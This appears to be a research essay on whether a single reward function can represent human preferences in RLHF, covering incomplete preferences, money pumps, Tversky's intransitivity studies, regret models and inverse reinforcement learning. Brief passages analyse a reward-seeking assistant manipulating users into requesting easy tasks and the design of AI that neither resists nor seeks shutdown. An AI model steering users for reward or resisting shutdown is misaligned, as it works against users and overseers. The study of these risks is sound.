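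| Option | Freedom | Security | Utility if freedom has 30% of the weight | Utility if freedom has 70% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Democracy with slightly more security | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Richer country without political freedom | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 4.1 |

This rule is very cautious. The democracy would beat the richer country only if its security score reached 9, and many people would choose it at a much lower score. A less cautious method uses a set of utility functions. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms leaves preferences that can be represented by a set of expected utilities rather than a single one. The person prefers an option when every function in the set ranks it higher.

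Suppose the person thinks freedom deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight but can't be more precise. The last two columns show the utilities at each end of that range. The improved democracy beats the original at every weight in the range, but it beats the richer country only at some of them, so that gap remains. If the improved democracy's security score rose above 6, it would beat the richer country at every weight in the range, and the gap would close.

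Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest interval-valued utilities, which give each option a range instead of a number. These can lose information. In this example, the democracy has a range of 4.1 to 6.9 and the improved democracy 4.8 to 7.2. If an option wins only when its whole range lies above the other's, the improved democracy does not beat even the original. Their other suggestion, the conditional preference network, stores rules such as "if the user is grieving, prefer a gentle tone, other things being equal".

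All these methods require judgments that people may be unable to make. Someone who cannot weigh freedom against security probably can't say that the limits are exactly 30% and 70% either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful partly because they are compact, and that a complete list of someone's comparisons would take too much space and give little guidance on new choices. They conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences. How good the approximation is depends on how often those preferences have gaps, which the migration example cannot show.

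### When one scale is good enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't want developers to abandon reward functions. They think people are usually willing to trade off their values in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, so a reward function can represent their preferences well enough there. This applies to much of RLHF, where annotators usually judge how well a response carries out one request. But people also bring chatbots serious moral and practical dilemmas, which fall outside these narrow contexts.

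Pursuing reward across many contexts creates another difficulty. Suppose an AI system's reward depends on the user's instruction, and its expected reward is 9 for an easy task and 6 for a hard one. If the system tries to increase its total reward, it has a reason to persuade the user to ask for easy tasks. A chatbot rewarded for one response at a time during training has less opportunity to learn this than an assistant that works with someone for months.

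Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest incomplete preferences as a remedy. The system would rank the outcomes of each task but have no preference about which series of tasks it is given. They adapted the idea from Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to build systems that neither resist nor seek shutdown. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer such preferences at scale.

### Norms for an assistant

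Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with the norms of a good assistant instead of the user's preferences. It would not presume to know exactly what the user wants. When the user faces a hard choice, it would help them understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would respect the values behind a request, which might conflict with the request itself, and it might refuse to help someone harm others.

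They argue that RLHF already aims at norms of this kind. When a company asks which response is more helpful or less harmful, annotators judge how well each response meets a standard, and need not say which they would prefer to receive. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about the standard, as a teacher's marks are evidence about what counts as a good essay. Developers are therefore mistaken if they think they are recovering the "true reward function" in someone's head.

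Different systems would have different norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while an assistant should avoid harmful language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these norms, because counting preferences can ignore legitimate objections. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, a majority vote would allow it, even though the copyright owners might reasonably expect a veto.

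People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome, and that groups can use separate systems where these do little harm to others. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But someone has to work out what those norms would be, and if a company does it, the result may differ little from the model specifications that companies already publish.

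### Thick models of value

Philosophers call concepts such as honesty and cruelty "thick" because they both describe and evaluate, and call "better" "thin" because it evaluates but describes almost nothing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this distinction. It proposes "thick models of value", structured representations that include what a value is for and how it relates to other values. These models are meant to separate values from other influences on choice such as addiction, represent values that people hold collectively, and apply values sensibly in new situations.

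Critics object that preferences mix values with other influences, such as social pressure. Someone who puts their career before their relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Written principles have a different weakness, which is that they can support conflicting responses. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful might support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Without an account of how helpfulness relates to learning and integrity, the response in each new case depends on how the language model happens to interpret the text.

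Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure. Designers can limit what counts as a value, for instance by excluding what people want only as a means to something else. They can require a connection to real practices, or test whether a value still seems good from many points of view. They can also ask whether one value improves on another, perhaps by covering something the other leaves out.

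Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who first answers "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, on reflection, care whether the girl can talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Their judgments form a graph, and an algorithm uses it to pick the wisest values.

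In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging, but people can find a procedure fair even if it does not capture what they care about. The graph also still requires a ranking, since choosing the winning values means ranking them for a given situation. Edelman and colleagues say that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

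Such models seem to be unusual in the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. It classed 66% of the papers' accounts of value as thin and only 3% as thick.

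These figures partly reflect how the researchers found the papers. They started from four influential papers, including those by Christiano, Bai, Ouyang and their colleagues, and looked for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Papers on RLHF tend to use preferences and maximise a reward. The figures for thick and thin accounts are also less reliable than the others, because pairs of raters agreed on that question only 53% of the time, compared with about 85% on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles.

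While Edelman and colleagues look to formal models for an alternative, Smart and colleagues look to anthropology. They think that values take their meaning from particular cultures and circumstances, so they are wary of treating them as universal or easy to measure. They also claim that anyone who optimises preferences must believe that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single value. This claim is too strong, because someone who uses a reward function as an as-if representation needs people's choices to be consistent, but can still believe that people care about many different things and acquired their values from their culture.

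### A system has to choose something

A natural reply to the argument from incommensurable values is that a system that acts will make trade-offs anyway. If a chatbot recommends one of two options to a user, it has in effect put that option ahead of the other. Developers might as well state the trade-off in a reward function, where they can inspect it.

Thornley answers that having to choose does not make someone indifferent, because they can choose arbitrarily. But training can turn annotators' arbitrary choices into a consistent choice by the chatbot. If annotators who could not rank two careers happened to choose the first slightly more often, the reward model would score it slightly higher, and the trained chatbot might recommend it to nearly everyone.

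People can also have sensible ways of choosing when their preferences are incomplete. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that people lack a definite preference when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for what is at stake. They can still choose, for example by relying only on the beliefs they are confident enough about. An annotator might rank two recipes on a hunch, but not two cancer treatments. Hill's theory concerns preferences that are incomplete because beliefs are uncertain, which better information might resolve. But the person deciding whether to emigrate could know everything about both countries and still be unable to rank them.

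### Trading an egg for an album

Some philosophers argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose a collector owns the egg and a dollar, and has a preferential gap between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg plus the dollar. The collector trades the egg and the dollar to a dealer for the album, then trades the album back for the egg alone, losing a dollar. This can happen even if the collector knew about both offers from the start. Johan Gustafsson discusses this kind of trade, called a money pump, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and concludes that rational people must have complete preferences.

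Thornley points out that the collector's preferences never forced them to accept. They could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After trading the egg and a dollar for the album, they would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing is consistent with their preferences, since they don't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects against every money pump of this kind, provided the collector has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can plan ahead.

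Other policies work less well. John Wentworth once defended an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, and so never trades mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. For example, suppose the collector owns only the egg and trades only for things they strictly prefer. The dealer offers the album for the egg, and would then give the egg and a dollar for the album. The collector refuses the first trade and so misses the dollar.

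Thornley replies that the refusal comes from a short-sighted rule, not from the incomplete preferences. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers a better rule, under which an agent compares whole plans and rejects any whose outcome is worse than another available plan's. The collector could then end up with the album or with the egg and a dollar, but not with the egg alone. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule avoid such losses under a wide range of conditions, including some kinds of uncertainty.

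The rule might protect the agent only by making it act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that picking one plan arbitrarily does not create a preference for it. A mule that can't compare hay with water still has to walk towards one of them, and could just as well have walked towards the other. A reader who commented on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that under the rule the agent still completes its preferences, only at the start.

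*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that people with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if they accept a plausible principle, that one should not prefer an option to another that never does worse. That would expose them to a more serious money pump. Petersen's results require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one, which is weaker than full transitivity, so the objection may not apply to all of them.

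Thornley seems right that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses, at least for an agent that plans ahead. But this dispute matters more for designing AI systems than for describing annotators. If people do have preferential gaps, no single reward function represents their preferences, even if the gaps are proven irrational. Such a proof would at most give developers a reason to build systems without gaps, and those systems would then have to settle questions that the people they learned from had left open.

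### Scoring the assistant's replies

A defender of RLHF can accept much of this argument and still train a reward model, because people who can't rank two options may easily rank replies about them. Suppose a user asks whether to emigrate. One reply tells them to stay, another tells them to go, and a third explains what they would gain and lose and asks what matters most to them. An annotator who could not choose between staying and going might still think the third reply is best.

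A reward function could give the third reply 2 points and the others 0. If the annotator has a gap between the first two, the function would wrongly treat them as equally good, but this would do little harm because training would favour the third reply. The norm of staying neutral on hard choices would become part of the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something close to this. They propose training assistants on human judgments of good assistance, and they name RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness as a step towards it. Much of their proposal therefore keeps the reward function but changes what it means.

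But the norms themselves can be impossible to rank against each other. Suppose a dying patient asks whether a treatment is likely to work. One reply states the poor odds plainly, and another is gentler but leaves the patient with too much hope. Annotators who care about both honesty and kindness may be unable to rank the replies, yet the assistant has to decide how much to tell the patient. A reward model would still score both replies, and better formatting might be enough to decide which one scores higher.

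## Do human choices behave as if one reward function produced them?

A reward function rules out some patterns of choice, so people's choices can provide evidence about whether they have one, though a reward model's scores can't show this. Psychologists have looked for the ruled-out patterns since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles.

### What a reward function rules out

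Someone with a fixed reward function who never made mistakes would always make the same choice between the same two outputs, and would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, so researchers measure choice rates such as P(A over B) and test whether those rates meet certain conditions. The table covers the case where a person usually chooses A over B and B over C.

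| Condition | What it requires | What a failure refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry rule | The odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C | Logistic noise |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | P(A over C) is at least as high as each of the other two rates | Any noise that depends only on the difference in rewards |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | P(A over C) is at least 0.5 | Any fixed reward function under which the better output usually wins |
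| Triangle inequality | P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1 | Any changing set of rankings that the person applies without error |

With the earlier rates of 0.73 for A over B and 0.88 for B over C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a rate of exactly 0.95 for A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.88, the triangle inequality at least 0.61, and weak stochastic transitivity at least 0.50. A rate of 0.90 would therefore refute only the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. A rate of 0.40 would rule out any fixed reward function, unless the person tends to pick the worse output.

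Measuring these rates takes many repeated choices, because noise alone can produce circles. Suppose a person's rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and they choose once between each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the three choices form a circle about 6% of the time. If the person flips a coin for each choice, the choices form a circle 25% of the time.

A reward function also implies that a preference between two outputs doesn't depend on which other outputs are shown. If an annotator prefers A to B when they see only those two, adding C should not make them prefer B to A. If adding C changed the odds of A over B without reversing the preference, that would contradict Luce's choice axiom, and with it the Bradley-Terry model, but a reward function could still represent the preference.

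Small effects of screen position are compatible with a reward function too. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and appearing on the left is worth an extra 0.5. The annotator then picks A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% of the time when it is on the right. A developer can cancel most of this effect by randomizing the positions. But if the annotator mostly picks whichever answer is on the left, a function of the answers alone explains very little of the annotator's behavior.

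Rewording the question or waiting a week should not reverse a preference either. If it does, no single reward function fits the person's preferences, though a separate one for each wording or week may. The preference reversals between choosing and pricing bets are an example.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce circular choices, not to measure how common they are. He used five gambles. The first, a, offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last, e, offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were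 far apart.

He tried this on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices fitted the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their answers. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violations were statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One participant explained afterwards that he went by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his choices circular, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

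This is the same kind of rule as choosing the more accurate answer unless the accuracy scores are close. How often it produces circular choices depends on the options. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version of the test, and 13 of them met his criterion for circular choices. The number was 6 when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning, and 8 when he cut the differences in prizes from 25 cents to 10.

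In a second experiment, which was closer to annotation, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. The instructions said that intellectual ability would matter most, that the other scores had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Tversky again selected participants, 15 out of 36, and built a set of applicants to suit each person's apparent threshold. Their choices among three applicants were circular 31% of the time. He calculated that the rate would be about 20% for people with transitive preferences who made errors, and about 30% for people using the threshold rule.

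Tversky also proved that choices can form a circle even when a person uses all the available information. Suppose a person compares two options feature by feature, converts each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. With three or more features, this method is guaranteed to avoid circles only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. An annotator who gives large differences extra weight by squaring them doesn't meet this condition, so their choices can form a circle.

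| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A beats B by 9 to 8, because its lead of 3 in accuracy counts for 9 and B's two leads of 2 count for 4 each. B beats C by the same score, with a lead of 3 in clarity against two leads of 2. But C beats A by 16 to 2, because C leads by 4 in tone and A leads by only 1 in accuracy and in clarity. This annotator uses every score, and no reward function can represent the choices because they form a cycle.

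Tversky thought people were more likely to compare options feature by feature when the display presented them that way, and more likely to judge each option as a whole when they saw one at a time. If he was right, developers might get labels that fit a reward function by showing annotators one answer at a time.

### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that results like Tversky's don't show that anyone has circular preferences. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always chooses the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking changes from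 day to day but is transitive on each day.

Another adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. His choices look more sensible and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they violate the triangle inequality, so no mixture of rankings can produce them without errors. If he always chose the nearest place, for example, he would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time, wherever he taught.

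Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality instead of weak stochastic transitivity. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated it at least slightly, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The participant who chose option e over option a 85% of the time passed the test. Regenwetter and colleagues add that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistics of Tversky's own test and found that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

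They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected for circular choices. Each student chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five: Tversky's gambles with updated prizes, gambles that were all worth $8.80 on average, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the triangle inequality significantly, and both came from the same student. Two or three false positives would be unsurprising at the usual 5% threshold. In simulations with choice rates drawn at random from those that violate the inequality, the test detected the violation 77% of the time.

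This is good evidence against widespread circular preferences, but it does not show that people have a single reward function. The adviser's choices pass the test perfectly, yet a reward model fitted to them would give all three meeting places the same score and predict a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Her teaching schedule is hidden context, which affects a comparison but is missing from the data. If the model took the day as an input, it could predict every choice. In RLHF, the hidden context might be an annotator's mood or the last few answers they read, and developers rarely record either.

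The test also assumes that each choice is an independent draw from the person's mixture of rankings. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts this approach with one that some psychologists prefer. They ask each question at least twice, use the changed answers to estimate how often people make errors, and then check whether errors alone would account for the circles.

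Researchers still disagree about how common circular choices are. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and fitted a simplified version of his feature-by-feature model to each person's choices. The model fitted most people very well, and many of them violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. On the adviser's account, these people could have had several rankings, but Tversky's model explains more because it predicts where the circular choices will appear, while the adviser's account only allows for them.

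Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first has a 5 in 9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna found that circles could be the most common pattern of choice between lotteries of this general kind, even after they considered explanations that combined transitive preferences with noise. They also found that adding or removing options systematically changed people's choices, which a fixed reward function does not allow.

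*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports that people with damage to part of the frontal lobe changed their answers more, but their preferences were still transitive. Their inconsistency seems to have come from shifting rankings rather than circular ones.

### Predicting thousands of choices

In a 2021 *Science* paper, Peterson and colleagues collected choices between gambles on a very large scale and used machine learning to find the theory that best predicted them. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, standard theories left much of the variation in these choices unexplained, even when the researchers used neural networks to find the best possible curves for them. These theories included expected utility and prospect theory, which allows for people distorting probabilities and judging outcomes as gains or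 losses. The best model was a mixture of earlier theories whose form depended on details of the gambles, such as the largest prize and how much the outcomes varied.

The result is stronger evidence against simple utility formulas than against reward functions in general. A complicated formula is still a reward function as long as the score it gives a gamble doesn't depend on the other gamble on offer, and a large neural network can represent very complicated formulas.

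Better prediction may also reflect the quality of the data. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, examined choices13k, the dataset Peterson and colleagues had used. In some pairs, one gamble was clearly better because, for any amount, it gave at least as good a chance as the other of winning that much or more. Participants consistently split more evenly between the gambles in these pairs than participants in other datasets did. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants' choices were noisier. A flexible model trained on such data might learn how carelessly people answered as well as what they wanted, and so might a reward model trained on the choices of hurried annotators.

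People's explanations of their choices suggest that they change their approach to fit the problem. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to classify the reasons people wrote for their choices between gambles. The choices implied by those reasons matched the actual choices 95% of the time. The reasons varied mainly with the structure of the problem, and less from person to person. If annotators behave similarly, developers could learn more from asking for a reason with each label than from recruiting a more varied group. But people can invent a convincing reason after choosing.

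Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, tested the theory that a person's utility function adapts to how their wealth grows. They put participants in environments with different patterns of wealth growth and estimated a separate utility function for each environment. If the theory is right, a function that fits a person's choices in one environment might not fit the same person's choices in another.

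### Partial return and regret

A gamble has only one outcome, but a robot or a game-playing system acts over many steps. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators comparing two clips tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return, because it counts only what happens during the clip. They propose that people judge clips by regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

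regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total still possible from the end).

Suppose a vehicle is four steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it moves two steps towards the goal, and in the other it moves two steps away.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best total still possible at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −2 | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 |
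| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −6 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts an even split. If choices depend on the difference in regret instead, the Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(4 − 0), so people should prefer the first clip 98% of the time. Most people would surely agree that moving towards the goal is better.

When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of the decision, not its result. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but also some regret, because buying the ticket was a bad bet.

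To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing people who seemed not to understand the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.69 for a model that always predicted 50%, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret.

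Regret therefore predicted the choices better, but neither model came close to predicting them all. A model that gave every recorded choice a probability of about 57% would have a loss of 0.57, and one that gave every choice about 54% would have a loss of 0.62. Participants could also say that two clips were equally good, and no model of this kind can get a loss below 0.69 on those answers.

Knox and colleagues then used the preferences to learn reward functions. With small amounts of data, the regret assumption led to near-perfect driving more often. With large amounts, both assumptions worked well.

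The researchers had taught participants the reward function as dollar amounts, so the experiment shows how people turn a known reward function into choices, not whether they have one when nobody supplies it. It refutes the assumption that people choose between clips by comparing the sum of the rewards in each. A reward function could still represent their choices between clips, since the negative of regret is also a single number for each clip.

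The distinction matters little for ordinary chatbots. When two responses answer the same prompt and each ends the task, the best possible total reward from the start is the same for both, and no reward remains to be earned. The difference in regret is then just the difference in reward. But an annotator who compares two unfinished attempts at a task, such as two partly written programs, has to decide whether to count what each could still become.

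### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge clips by regret but developers assume they judge by partial return, the reward model can learn the optimal advantage instead of the reward. A step's advantage is 0 if it is the best one available, and otherwise is minus the amount by which it falls short of the best. In the example, each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and each step away has an advantage of −2, because the vehicle wastes a move and then needs another to get back.

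A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages. The regret model can therefore be written as

P(A over B) = σ(sum of advantages in A − sum of advantages in B).

This is the partial-return formula with advantages in place of rewards. A developer who fits the usual model to such choices can get a perfect fit and mistake the advantages for rewards.

The mistake is often harmless. No step has a positive advantage, so a system trained on exact advantages does best by choosing the best step every time. This may explain why the usual method works well in practice even though it describes people's choices poorly.

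But advantages depend on the environment in which people made the comparisons. Suppose someone later builds a wall across the vehicle's path. Under the true rewards, the vehicle loses 1 point each time it pushes against the wall, so it should go around. Under the old advantages, it still loses nothing for trying to move towards the goal, but loses 2 points for stepping away to go around. The vehicle could push against the wall forever, because the learned scores reflect which steps were best before the wall existed rather than what the annotators cared about.

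### Teaching people to fit the model

Developers could train people to choose the way a preference model assumes, rather than change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught all participants the game's rewards, then tried to make some choose by partial return and others by regret. The table shows whether each group's choices moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

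| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

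The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that regret training didn't carry over to a new game because calculating regret tired people out. The control group's choices in that game also already matched regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

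The wording of a question could also have unexpected effects. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would then consider the reward in the clip together with the value of where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards the regret model, which they had been trying to encourage with a different question.

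All these experiments held the rewards fixed, yet people's choices changed with what they had learned and, to a lesser extent, with how the question was worded. One reward function can therefore produce several patterns of choice, and a developer who doesn't know which pattern annotators are following may infer the wrong reward function. The groups were small, so the size of the wording effects is uncertain.

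Choices that fit a preference model more closely don't always produce better reward functions. In most of the experiments, the reward functions learned from the changed choices worked better than those learned from the control group's choices. But when people learned to choose by partial return in the original game, their choices fitted the model more closely and the resulting reward functions worked worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse results to information that partial return leaves out, even when people apply it consistently.

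If a company trains annotators until their labels satisfy the Bradley-Terry model, a good fit is evidence that the training worked, not that annotators would have chosen that way on their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say researchers should treat RLHF labels more like survey answers than observations of stable preferences. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

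### Tests on AI judges

Researchers can run the same tests more easily on language models, because a model will answer thousands of questions and does not remember its earlier answers unless the prompt includes them. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a thorough version for models choosing between films. It checks whether a model answers the same pair consistently and whether its rankings agree across five runs and across changes in wording. It then counts circles among groups of three films and compares the number with two baselines, coin flips and simulated choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The second baseline matters because even a model with a perfect reward function would produce some circles through noise. Finally, it tests whether the fitted scores predict choices left out of the fitting.

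Researchers usually treat circles in AI judgments as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a model, like the adviser, may use different rankings on different occasions. It finds that a mixture of several rankings predicts the model's choices better than a single ranking does. An average ranking can then look stable even though individual users get answers based on quite different priorities.

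These results are about the models, not the people who trained them. A company that replaces annotators with an AI judge needs to know whether the judge is consistent, but the judge's consistency is not evidence that people's choices are consistent.

### Human comparisons of chatbot answers

AI researchers sometimes take it for granted that human preferences form cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that human preferences exhibit cycles, which occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Tversky's experiments support this explanation for some people and some options. They don't show how often cycles occur with ordinary chatbot answers, because he selected both his participants and his options to produce them.

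Checking the probabilities that reward models predict is a weaker test. Anthropic's reward model for helpfulness predicted choice probabilities very accurately, which supports the logistic curve on average. But predictions could be accurate on average even if annotators' choices ran in a circle like the adviser's. The best-fitting reward model would again predict 50% for each pair, and if the dataset listed the answers in random order, annotators would choose the first one listed 50% of the time.

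A more direct test is to see whether a model that can represent circles predicts new choices better than an ordinary reward model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes such a model, the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, A has the numbers a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and the strength of the preference for A is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

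Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as it should. If A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a strength of 0.87. The logistic function converts that strength into a probability of about 70% that the winner is preferred in each pair.

Disagreement between annotators also raises the question of whether they share a reward function. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error around shared rewards. But *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 paper by Michael Zhang and colleagues, finds that most disagreements come from causes such as unclear tasks and differences over style, not from mistakes. Its other categories are differences over when a chatbot should refuse and annotation errors. If a user asks for "a short history of Rome", one annotator may want a paragraph and another a page, so they can disagree every time even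 when both apply their standards carefully.

Asking annotators the same question twice would help to separate these causes. If annotators share one reward function and make independent errors, two annotators should agree about as often as one annotator repeats their own earlier answer. Suppose annotators repeat their own answers 90% of the time but agree with each other only 73% of the time, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's trained contractors agree. If every pair of responses is equally hard to judge, two annotators must prefer different responses in about 21% of pairs, and more careful labelling would not make them agree on those pairs.

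## Can a reward function be recovered from human choices?

Even if an annotator has a reward function, it may be impossible to recover from their choices. If two different functions would lead to exactly the same choices, nobody can tell from those choices which one the annotator has.

Whether a reward function can be recovered still bears on whether one exists. If no possible evidence could favour one function over its rivals, it is unclear what it means to call it the annotator's real reward function. Someone who claims only that annotators choose as if they had a reward function can accept this, because any function that reproduces the choices will do, but someone who thinks a reward function causes the choices needs one of the candidates to be the right one. Developers also have to pick one, and functions that fit everything annotators do equally well can still imply different behaviour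 for a chatbot.

### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does, such as the route a driver takes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything. If every route earns the driver nothing, all routes are equally good, so a zero reward fits whichever route they take and can't explain why they chose it.

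Researchers avoid such answers by adding a second requirement, as IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains. For example, they may choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a more useful answer, but the driver's behaviour doesn't show that the widest margin is the right criterion.

RLHF rules out the zero reward in another way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose each of two outputs half the time if the rewards are equal, so a 73% preference for one output contradicts equal rewards. But this works only because the model already specifies how rewards lead to choices.

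### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred from behaviour without such a model. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. Several different pairs of reward function and planner can explain why an annotator picks answer A over answer B.

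| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | A |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | A |
| Indifferent: picks A from habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | A |

A chatbot trained on the first reward function would learn to give A, and one trained on the second would learn to give B. Training on the third would favor neither.

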